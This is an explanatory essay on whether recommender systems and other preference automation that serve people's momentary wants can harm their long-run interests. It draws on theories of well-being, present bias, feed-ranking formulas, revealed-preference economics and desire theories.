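# Whether automatically satisfying people's immediate wants can harm their long-run interests

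## Momentary wants, long-run interests and the systems that serve them

Recommender systems are algorithms that choose which few videos, posts, songs or products each user sees from a very large stock. They are the most familiar case of preference automation, in which a system infers what a person wants and supplies it without the person deciding each time. AI assistants are a newer case. Much of this automation is useful, since nobody can look through millions of videos. The question is whether a system can correctly infer what people want at each moment and still make their lives worse.

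Suppose a man opens a video app at ten in the evening. He has work in the morning and means to stop at eleven, but at midnight he is still watching. Each time a video ended, the app started another and he watched it, so the app correctly predicted what he would watch all evening. In the morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, gives staying up late as its example of behaviour that recommendations can steer people into and that they later regret.

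### What is good for a person, and what a person prefers

Whether the evening went badly for him depends on what is good for a person. Philosophers use the word well-being for whatever is good for someone in itself, rather than as a means to something else, as money is. In everyday use the word tends to refer to health, but in philosophy it covers how well a life is going for the person living it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A person's long-run interest is whatever would make that life go better as a whole. Welfarism is the view that only well-being is valuable in itself. It doesn't specify what well-being is, so two welfarists can disagree about whether the man's evening went badly for him.

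The standard theories of well-being fall into three families. Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a hedonist would weigh the fun of the extra hour against a dull, irritable day. Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Their verdict depends on which wants count, because at eleven the man wanted another video and also wanted to be rested. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Someone who holds such a theory may think the evening a poor one because of what it crowded out, even if the man has no regrets. On any of these theories he might have been better off stopping, though this is hard to argue on a desire theory that counts only the desires of the moment.

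The word "preference" also has several meanings. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, such as clicking, buying or watching. A stated preference is what the person reports when asked. A reflective preference is what the person endorses after thinking about it with the relevant information. The man's viewing reveals a preference for more comedy clips. If a survey asked him, he might say that he wanted more science. If he looked at a record of his viewing hours and remembered how he had felt in the mornings, he might conclude that the comedy was fine but that he wanted to stop at eleven. A survey answer is no more reflective than a click if the person gives it in two seconds or in order to look serious, so stated and reflective preferences can also differ.

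Economists had a practical reason for turning to the preferences that choices reveal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, whereas economists can observe choices, rank them and put prices on them. Platforms rely more on engagement (measured use, such as clicks, shares and time spent) than on surveys for a similar reason. As Moehring and colleagues note, engagement data are much cheaper to collect in bulk.

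Users can often tell their momentary wants from their long-run interests. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of social media feeds, young adults clearly distinguished content that tends to draw engagement from content they thought an ideal feed should prioritise. However, their answers partly reflected concern about what other people ought to see, so they don't only describe what the participants thought was good for themselves.

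Nor does it help as much as one might hope to sort behaviour into considered and unconsidered kinds. Moehring and colleagues place user signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. They put long watch time at the deliberative end, alongside writing a long comment or filling in a survey, and count scrolling for long periods as impulsive. Two hours of autoplaying video could go in either box. (They do also list watch time among the ambiguous signals.)

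### Why the plan gives way

Present bias is the habit of giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that people reverse their own plans when the moment comes. Suppose that staying up from eleven to midnight gives the man 6 units of well-being at the time and takes away 10 the next day, and that he counts anything later than now at half its value. The day before, both effects are in the future, so he halves both, gets (6 − 10)/2 = −2, and plans to stop at eleven. When eleven comes, he halves only the next day's loss, gets 6 − 5 = +1, and stays up. He has learned nothing new about the videos or about mornings, and changes his mind only because the hour is now the present.

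Ordinary impatience does not cause this reversal. If he halved the value of things for each day of delay, the sum at eleven would still be 6 − 5 = +1, but the day before it would have been 3 − 2.5 = +0.5, so he would have planned to stay up and then done so. The reversal happens because he gives extra weight to the present. When he gives everything later half weight, it happens for any hour of viewing worth between 5 and 10, because he stays up if the hour is worth more than 5 but plans to only if it is worth more than 10.

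Without the halving, the hour leaves him 4 worse off (6 − 10 = −4). Treating that figure as the truth about his interests favours what he wanted when he made the plan over what he wants on the sofa, which is natural but needs an argument. It is better established that people do depart from their own plans in this way. The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who concluded that people use more digital media today than they would have chosen in advance.

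### How a feed is ranked

The app has to find the man's next video among millions. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual procedure from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same basic stages across the major platforms:

- **Moderation.** Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for demotion later.
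- **Candidate generation.** The system cuts what is left to about 500 items that might plausibly interest this user. It may take recent posts from accounts that the user follows, or run a small, cheap version of the main prediction model over everything.
- **Ranking.** Each candidate gets a score, and the system sorts by score.
- **Re-ranking.** The system adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Instagram, for example, has marked down successive posts by the same author.

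The user then sees the top of the list.

Predicted wants enter at the ranking stage. Machine-learning models, trained on records of past behaviour, estimate the probability that this user will like the item, comment on it, share it and so on. A formula known as the value model then adds up the estimates, with a weight on each. Brown reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

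Pr(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item. The three negative terms are quality penalties. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

In one invented post, a local councillor whom the reader follows attacks a parking scheme, and the replies turn into a quarrel. In another, an old friend writes that she has found a job after a long search. If asked, the reader would immediately say that she would rather see the friend's news. The formula does not specify a unit for dwell time, so this example uses minutes.

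| Term | Weight | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points | Friend's news: prediction | Friend's news: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
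| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3.44** | | **2.15** |

The quarrel ranks above the friend's good news, even though the reader is twelve times as likely to like the friend's post and the penalties have taken almost a full point off the quarrel's score. It ranks higher because she will probably spend 48 seconds reading it, compared with 15 seconds on the friend's post. If the weight on dwell time were below about 1.65, instead of 4, the friend's post would rank higher.

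The weights therefore matter a good deal, and platforms set them in various ways. Some personalise them for each user, according to Thorburn and colleagues, and some use an algorithm to find the weights that most improve a single overriding measure, such as retention (whether users keep coming back). The code that X (2026) released in May for its "For You" feed still uses the same basic structure. A neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions on each post, and the post's score is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

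X published the weights themselves in August, as Slashdot reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of that code, lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of dwell time. The weight on a reply to an original post rises to 20 when two people follow each other. Suppose that the friend follows the reader back and the councillor does not. On those three terms alone, the friend's news now scores 3.36 and the quarrel about 1.22, so the order reverses. Without the higher reply weight, the friend's news would score 1.11 and rank just below the quarrel. But that weight multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's news that the reader would be glad to see but would not answer gains almost nothing from it.

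Developers of AI assistants commonly ask people to compare answers, train a model to predict which answers people will approve of, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher on that prediction. People usually judge an answer right after reading it, before they have experienced its consequences.

### The argument that better service can do harm

These pieces fit together into an argument:

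1. The system selects what it predicts the person will choose, or approve of, in the moment.
2. What a person chooses in the moment sometimes departs from that person's long-run interest.
3. The data that the system works from do not show when this happens.
4. Selecting for predicted momentary choice favours the cases in which choice and interest depart.
5. So a system that serves momentary wants more accurately can leave a person with less well-being.

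Premise 1 is roughly right, though it simplifies, since some platforms also apply quality penalties and run surveys. Moehring and colleagues list retention and time spent as TikTok's two key measures. Few people would deny premise 2 outright. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) states it cautiously, saying that entertaining content may satisfy short-term needs while more informative content may have longer-term benefits. The serious disagreement is over how often immediate wants and long-run interests diverge, and who can judge when they do.

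Brown gives an example that supports premise 3. Someone scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more, or this one may have caught her eye even though she thinks it a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or she may not have been watching at all because her spouse had started talking. The record shows twelve seconds in every case. Brown argues that such records are a poor guide to second-order desires, meaning desires about which desires to have, but the point also applies to long-run interests on any theory of what those are. Moehring and colleagues take a similar example from a formal model of engagement and benefit. A party host sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest had been trying to eat better. Premise 3 is true of systems that rely on behaviour, but it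 weakens as they draw on other evidence, as the host could by asking the guest.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If people's choices departed from their interests only at random, predicting those choices better might well help people on the whole, even if it sometimes harmed them. The argument therefore requires that ranking systematically favor content that people choose against their interests. There is some reason to think it does. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that the closer a post comes to breaking the platform's rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Moehring and colleagues quote the remark but dispute his description of the pattern as natural. They attribute it to design, because ranking by engagement rewards creators for making such posts. If they are right, premise 4 is stronger,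 since the supply of tempting material grows in response to the ranking.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes more direct evidence from a study of X. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on a standard scale of 19 basic values, then compared posts from the accounts each user had chosen to follow with posts in the algorithmic feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. This finding concerns stated values and does not show that anyone was worse off, since people sometimes benefit from reading things they disagree with.

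The man's evening shows how greater accuracy could itself cause harm. Suppose an older, less accurate version of the app would have offered him an hour worth only 4. At eleven the sum would have been 4 − 5 = −1, so he would have gone to bed and lost nothing. The improved app offers an hour worth 6, so he stays up and ends 4 worse off. If a further improvement makes the hour worth 12, he stays up, loses the same 10 in the morning and ends 2 better off. On these numbers, better service harms him only while the hour is worth between 5 and 10, the range in which he breaks his own plan. The argument, if sound, therefore shows only that more accurate service can lower well-being. Only evidence about actual users can settle how often it does so, and for whom.

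Anyone who accepts the argument may want some check on wants before a system serves them. The check can come from the person's own reflection, as when the man sets a limit at lunchtime and the app stops at eleven because he told it to. It can also come from an outside standard, as when a platform, a parent or a regulator decides that two hours of video on a work night is bad for him and cuts it off whatever he thinks. The two may look identical on the night, and he may curse the app in both cases, but only the second is paternalism, because it interferes with his choice without his consent, for his own good. A theory of well-being doesn't settle which kind of check to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can believe in a demanding list of objective goods and still hold that nobody may impose it on anyone.

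Actual proposals tend to mix the two standards. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to offer feeds that serve "long-term user value", which they define by the user's own deliberative, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. Their standard is therefore the user's reflection, but for minors they would require such a feed as the default, so someone else makes at least the initial choice. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a system can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether it is then reasonable, or even obligatory, to thwart the user's expressed intention to watch them. Her own reflection is enough to justify withholding the videos if it would lead her to prefer not to see them, but only an outside standard could justify it if she has thought it over and still wants them.

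## The case for letting people's choices decide

Someone could reject both kinds of check and hold that a system should serve the wants people act on. On this view, it is enough that the man who watched until midnight got what he chose. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, takes two different reasons for this view from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that people are likely, on the whole, to be happier the more they can have what they would choose, or alternatively that it is simply a good thing for them to have it. Facts about late-night viewing could count against the first reason but not the second, which treats choice as worth respecting whatever comes of it.

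### Why economists stopped trying to measure pleasure

Economists turned to preferences because pleasure is difficult to measure. Bernheim explains why asking people how happy they are doesn't easily solve the problem. Someone with a gun to his head will report whatever happiness the gunman demands. Similarly, a policy might cut incomes by five per cent while encouraging a norm against complaining, and reports of happiness would then be a poor guide to its effects.

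Happiness also has no fixed unit. People who rate theirs from one to seven may use the middle of the scale for whatever is normal for them. Bernheim writes such a report as m + u − ū, where m is the midpoint, u is the person's current well-being and ū is the level that person expects. Suppose an app user's usual evening gives her 10 units of well-being. After a usual evening, she reports 4 + 10 − 10 = 4. If her evenings get worse until the usual one gives her only 6, she reports 4 + 6 − 6 = 4, and a yearly survey shows no change. Bernheim applies this to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that reported happiness does not rise over time as incomes do. If people rescale in this way, the finding is compatible with any relationship between income and happiness. Brain scans don't solve the problem, because researchers need people's reports or choices to identify which brain activity goes with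 pleasure.

Paul Samuelson, who began the revealed-preference approach in the 1930s, wanted a theory of consumers that didn't use the concept of utility. If all of someone's choices are consistent, an economist can use them to build a complete ranking of her options without knowing anything about her feelings. Economists can also use such a ranking to put a money value on a free service, by finding out how much people would want in return for giving it up.

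This is a good reason to study choices, but a weaker reason to think that well-being consists in getting what one chooses, since pleasure could be hard to measure and still be what matters. Amartya Sen objected that the method only makes sense if real preferences lie behind the choices. Bernheim adds that even perfectly consistent choices can mislead. Suppose a man always splits a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happiest if somebody else imposed the unequal split, as he would then have the money without the guilt. But none of his choices could reveal this, because if he chose to let somebody else impose it, he would feel responsible for that too. Bernheim therefore defines welfare in terms of choice, instead of treating choice as evidence of something hidden. That makes welfare tractable to study, but a rise in welfare defined this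 way does not by itself show that a person's life is going better.

### Mill, and who knows best

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that each person cares more about his own good than almost anyone else does, and knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances. When the public overrides an adult in a matter that concerns only him, it will therefore probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill concludes that society may compel someone in order to prevent harm to others, but not to make him happier.

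Mill opposes paternalism here. A rule against playing videos aloud on a train isn't paternalistic, because it protects the other passengers, not the person watching. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. They point out that the child is not making a mistake, since chocolate is pleasant and the child's wish makes sense in terms of every reason a two-year-old can understand. Mill exempted children from his principle, so the parent is not a counterexample to it.

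Mill was comparing the individual with the public, which knows people only in general. A recommender system may have records of thousands of this man's evenings, and of many people like him. If he expects to stop after one more clip and the system predicts five more, the prediction may well be right. Predicting what he will do is different from knowing what is good for him, and the system may have no record of his meeting at nine. But a platform trying to keep him watching needs only the prediction to choose the clip he is least likely to turn off. His choice is then weaker evidence of his interests than it would be if nobody had picked the options with his likely response in mind.

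As sellers get better at predicting what a person will choose, his choosing something becomes weaker evidence that it was good for him. Most of the case against compulsion still holds, however. A regulator knows less about him than he does, and probably less than the seller's app does, so Mill's warning still applies to the regulator.

### Habits that a person plans

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even addiction, which looks like the clearest case of people choosing against their own interests, can be rational, meaning that it can follow from a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In an interview that a blog reproduced as *Kevin Murphy on rational addiction* (2009), Murphy explained that a perfectly rational smoker realises that smoking today will raise his future demand for cigarettes, and takes this into account when he decides whether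 to smoke.

*Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015), a blog outline of a follow-up paper, gives a person's utility at time t as U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]. Here c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is the stock of "addictive capital" that past consumption builds up. With a harmful habit, a larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of use but makes a further dose worth more to him.

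Suppose a man is considering an online game. The first month of play would give him 8 units of well-being. By then he would have the habit, so each further month of play would give him −1. If he stopped, his first month without the game would give him −3, and after that the game would no longer affect his well-being. He knows all this and considers the first month and the year after it. Never starting would give him a total of 0, playing throughout would give him 8 − 12 = −4, and playing for one month and then stopping would give him 8 − 3 = 5. So he plays for a month, acquires the habit, quits and has a miserable month, all as he planned. Becker and Murphy likewise expected people to end strong addictions by going "cold turkey".

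The result depends on his sticking to the plan. If he has the present bias described earlier, and counts everything after the current month at half its value, he sees stopping in the second month as a loss of 3, and playing once more and stopping in the third as a loss of only 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. So each month he decides to stop the next month, and he ends the year on −4, with the same tastes and the same information about the game.

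Economists have used prices to test whether addicts look ahead. If smoking now raises the demand for cigarettes later, a smoker who plans should cut down as soon as he learns that cigarettes will cost more. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that earlier support for this prediction was very fragile. But they also found that monthly cigarette consumption fell after US states had passed tax increases and before the increases took effect, so smokers do look ahead to some extent. This doesn't show that smokers carry out their plans, because the man who keeps putting off quitting still gives the future half weight, and an announced price rise could make him cut down too. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others, so the theory probably describes them least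 well.

Gruber and Köszegi note that the standard model implies governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to other people. The main reason for that conclusion doesn't apply to someone who keeps breaking his own plans. Still, the theory shows that neither the strength of a habit nor the misery of quitting proves that starting was a mistake.

### Looking for the preferences behind the choices

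The argument so far has mostly assumed that a person's choices are consistent, but often they aren't. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then named the price at which they would sell it back, and their median price was $7.12. In a second experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. It's hard to believe that the time of choosing gives anyone a reason to want a different snack a week later, but the inconsistency doesn't tell us which snack was the right choice.

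Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification". The best-known version is in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008), which recommends arranging choices to make people better off by their own judgement. Their test is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A feed built on this principle would show the man what he would pick under those conditions. This sounds like correcting people without being paternalistic, since the standard is supposed to be their own.

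Infante and colleagues object that correcting people's choices for error treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. This approach uses psychology to explain the errors but assumes, without explanation, that the rational agent has consistent preferences. Choices that look rational need a psychological explanation as much as the others do, and there is no evidence that this explanation would involve a separate, error-free reasoner.

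In one thought experiment, an ordinary man called Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and every available piece of information. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, just as Joe does. Joe would then have no true preference between cake and fruit for the cafeteria's director to discover, even after years of study.

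Infante and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the inner agent is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. On the usual account, System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and helps when System 1 gets into difficulty. They see no reason to expect a system with that role to have a complete set of preferences of its own. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues instead that purification doesn't need an inner agent if rationality is a matter of structure rather than procedure. On the usual meaning of those terms, the standard would be whether a person's attitudes cohere, not what a hidden process of reasoning would produce. That removes the dubious psychology, but Joe could become coherent by always taking the cake or always taking the fruit, and coherence alone doesn't favour either.

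The critique is convincing for mugs and cakes, but less so for the man on the sofa. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, as when a household pays more than it has to for the same electricity. They also allow that a model with two competing systems may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. The man on the sofa means to stop at eleven every night and never does, which makes him more like that drug user than like Joe. He made the plan himself, so nobody has to imagine a hidden agent who wants him to go to bed.

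Purification also has a more modest use. A doctor who has to act for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Infante and colleagues do not object to her tidying the answers into a consistent set, provided that she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A platform that reduces conflicting clicks, likes and complaints to a single score is in a similar position, and the same condition should apply to it.

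### An interest in whatever one may come to want

If people have no complete ranking of their options, we can stop trying to satisfy one. Robert Sugden takes this approach in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Under his "Opportunity Criterion", which Thoma (2021) sets out in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a person gains whenever she keeps all her old options and gets at least one more. Joe's wants change with the display, but he doesn't need consistent wants to have an interest in the cafeteria selling both cake and fruit, because he can then get whichever he turns out to want.

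Sugden addresses his argument to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner. He belongs to the contractarian tradition, in which institutions must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. He thinks that people who know their choices are erratic may still want others to respect those choices. His argument is probably the best available case for serving incoherent wants, because it does not depend on people choosing well.

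Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, objects that opportunity is only a means. A woman who had every possible opportunity throughout her life but slept through all of it surely had a worse life than someone who had the same options and enjoyed using them. This is a good objection to opportunity as a theory of well-being. However, Sugden, in a reply to critics, holds that on a contractarian approach opportunity comes before welfare, so he could agree that the sleeper's life went badly and still say that nobody should have taken her options away. His argument gives a reason to leave people's options open, but it doesn't show that their lives go better when a system serves their momentary wants.

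The criterion also gives little guidance on ranking. As Thoma notes, it compares two sets of options only when one contains everything in the other. Adding a chronological feed beside the algorithmic one is therefore a clear gain. But two algorithmic feeds that put different videos at the top usually can't be compared in this way, and choosing what goes at the top is most of what a recommender does. A bedtime lock that the man can set for himself is also hard to judge by this criterion. Offering the lock gives him an extra option at lunchtime, but if he uses it he has one fewer at eleven, so the verdict depends on when you count his options.

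### Setting some choices aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) keeps choice as the guide to welfare but drops the assumption that choices always settle which option is better. On its rule, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The rule ignores features of the setting that shouldn't matter to an evaluator, such as the order of a display. If a customer never takes liquorice wherever the cafeteria puts it, as in an example of Thoma's, the rule counts the other snacks as better for her than liquorice. If she takes chocolate or bananas depending on which is at eye level, the rule doesn't rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no rule can draw finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice.

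At lunchtime the man would choose to stop watching at eleven, but at eleven he chooses to continue, so the rule doesn't settle which is better for him. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this pattern and decline to take sides. One could trust the earlier choice because he made it away from temptation, or the later one because people may fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Asking him at lunchtime which choice should count doesn't help, because his answer would still be a lunchtime judgment. Taking a majority doesn't help either, because the result depends on what is counted. He would choose to stop if asked on any earlier day, so stopping wins if one counts points of view. But he may face the actual decision mostly on the sofa, so continuing may win if one counts occasions.

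They do allow an evaluator to discard choices that a person made while failing to process the available information. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Stepping out does not show that they wanted to be hit. Mill made a similar argument about a man who is about to step on to an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river.

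In the pedestrians' case, an evaluator can more or less discard choices this way without already having a view of what is good, because the mistake is about where the traffic is. Bernheim later gave a stricter test, which Thoma reports. A choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen something else. Both conditions hold for a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she wrongly thinks they contain meat.

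Addiction is a harder case for letting choices decide. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when cues linked to the drug are present. They would therefore set aside choices made near those cues and follow others, such as commitments made in advance. Excluding choices because the brain mispredicts how rewarding the drug will be assumes that reward matters to the person. That is a view about what is good, though a minimal one that few people would dispute.

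If the man on the sofa knows how long the video is and how he will feel in the morning, he may not be misinformed. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments which stop people from carrying out "desired courses of action" could also be grounds for discarding a choice. But applying this to him assumes we already know whether the course he desires is the one he planned or the one he is taking, which is the question in dispute. An evaluator needs some further reason to side with the plan before discarding his eleven o'clock choice.

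What a person would want if he were ideally rational does not obviously show what is good for him now. Thoma imagines a person who would have no wish to read or learn if she knew everything that anyone has published. It doesn't follow that she shouldn't read now, when she knows very little. Fanciullo makes a similar point about tastes. Our perfectly rational selves might have interests so different from ours that getting what they prefer would leave us indifferent, or even upset. A perfectly rational self might also prefer to suffer some harm in another person's place, and satisfying that preference need not make anyone's own life go better.

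Thoma's solution is to start from people's actual ends and correct only their mistakes about how to achieve them. An ideal reasoner's conclusions then matter to the actual person because they serve that person's own ends. This answers the objection that Bernheim and Rangel's approach requires an inner rational agent, and it allows limited paternalism about means. But people's ends are often too vague to determine how much pleasure is worth giving up for better health, and then there is no mistake to correct. Even when there is a mistake, Thoma thinks it will be hard to get clear evidence of it without talking to the person.

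## Desire theories: which wants count towards a good life

Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, but nearly every version that philosophers defend allows that a system could harm people by getting better at satisfying their immediate wants. This is because people have many wants, at different times and about different things, and no life can satisfy them all.

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces part of the appeal of these theories to the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that whatever is good for someone must connect with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. On the standard form of the theory, a person benefits when what she wants happens, whether or not she feels satisfied, and she benefits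 more the more strongly she wants it.

### The wants of the moment

The simplest version is the present desire theory, which says that people are better off to the extent that they get what they currently want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an angry adolescent whose mother has told him he can't go to a nightclub. He is holding a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. If that is what he most wants then, the theory implies that pulling the trigger is best for him, which is absurd. He would be better off putting the gun down from any perspective, so it doesn't help to reply that the theory only measures how well off he is at that moment.

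A system built on this version would serve whichever want is strongest now. At eleven it would play the man on the sofa his next video, and it could count tomorrow's tiredness against doing so only to the extent that he already minds about it. This is the only desire theory that gives almost no support to the claim that satisfying immediate wants can harm long-run interests. A feed ranked purely by predicted clicks would come closer to applying this theory than any other desire theory.

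### Adding up a lifetime of wants

A summative desire theory counts all the desires in a person's life. Each satisfied desire adds to the total according to its strength, and each unmet desire subtracts from it. The boy with the gun would lose every satisfaction he might have had later, so the theory gives the right answer about him.

It also gives a plausible answer about the man on the sofa. If the extra hour satisfies his desires less at night than his tiredness frustrates them the next day, it leaves him worse off. We can say this without imagining a wiser version of him. Heathwood discusses a similar case, in which someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Heathwood says that eating the pie is good for him in itself, because he wants it, but bad for him all things considered, because the illness will frustrate many of his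 later desires.

Simple addition has its own problem. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines that somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug. If you accept, you will wake every morning from then on with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire will become very painful if you go without the drug for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

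Suppose the craving has a strength of 5. Meeting it every morning adds 5 × 365 = 1,825 units a year. You would also dislike being an addict. If that dislike has a strength of 2 and we count it every day, it subtracts 730, leaving a net gain of 1,095. The total would be negative only if the dislike were stronger than the craving, and Parfit thinks it would probably be much weaker, since the addiction causes you little trouble beyond carrying supplies. By this measure you are better off addicted, though all you gain is relief from a craving you didn't have before.

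A system that maximised this sum would favour wants it could satisfy easily and often. It would achieve a higher total with a user who had a daily craving than with one who had none, and a higher total still if it could cause the craving.

Parfit shows that we can't repair the theory by ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have. If you are in great pain, you have an intense desire not to be in that state, and you would much prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored this desire, it would imply that being in great pain could not be bad for you.

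Parfit has a second case against judging a life by adding up the value it contains. You can have fifty superb years, or a much longer life that is just worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If a superb day is worth 100 and a dull one is worth 1, the dull life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe it would ever be the better life. By the same arithmetic, hundreds of small satisfactions from a feed can outweigh something larger that they crowd out.

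### Wants about a life as a whole

Parfit prefers a global desire theory, which counts only desires about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and if you became one you would prefer to stop. The theory counts those preferences but not the morning cravings, because you already took the cravings into account when you formed your view of the life as a whole. With the 1,825 units from the cravings excluded, the theory implies that the injection would make your life worse.

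A system built on this version would have to find out what sort of life its users want and treat their clicks as, at most, evidence of that. If the man on the sofa wants to be someone who gets up early and works well, it would stop at eleven. If he is content, on the whole, to be someone who stays up watching comedy, it would carry on.

Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that the global theory is practically the same as the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, and that both make well-being far too easy to change. If you have studied some philosophy and decide one day that this is all that matters, then on either view your life could not be going better. If you decide the next day that all that matters is being King of England, your well-being falls from the maximum to the minimum, though you have only changed your mind. Plant also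 points out that children and some animals can't form a view of their lives as a whole, so on the global theory nothing could be good or bad for them. That makes the theory a poor guide for a video app that children use.

### Two senses of wanting

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, prefers to keep the sum and change which desires count towards it. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling badly wants to go for a walk in the country. Then a note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and with a sinking heart Gosling goes to keep him company. In one sense he must have wanted to visit his acquaintance more, since he could have taken the walk. But he could also truthfully say that he didn't want to visit him at all.

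Heathwood argues that "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, wanting something means being disposed to act to get it, so nobody can voluntarily do a thing without wanting to. In the other, which he calls genuine attraction, the person finds the thing appealing, feels some enthusiasm for it and tends to view it with pleasure. People often do things that do not attract them at all. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being.

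He supports this with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is strangely disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man gets nothing out of turning them on, and it seems to do him no good. Heathwood reads Parfit's addict similarly, as someone who takes the drug out of compulsion and without enthusiasm. If so, satisfying the craving does not benefit the addict, however often he does it. But if the addict really loves what the drug does for him, and there are no bad effects, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, much as being introduced to a new food or hobby would. Parfit's example rules out the harm that real addictions do to people's work, relationships or health, which makes this conclusion less shocking.

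A woman who voluntarily keeps watching a video wants to watch it in the behavioural sense, but it may not appeal to her. If she has stopped scrolling only because her spouse is talking, like Brown's viewer, she may not want to watch in either sense. Autoplay makes watching even weaker evidence of wanting, because the next clip plays without her doing anything. People often linger because they are enjoying themselves, so dwell time has some connection with attraction. But a system that equates the two will count the radio man as highly satisfied, even though turning on radios doesn't appeal to him.

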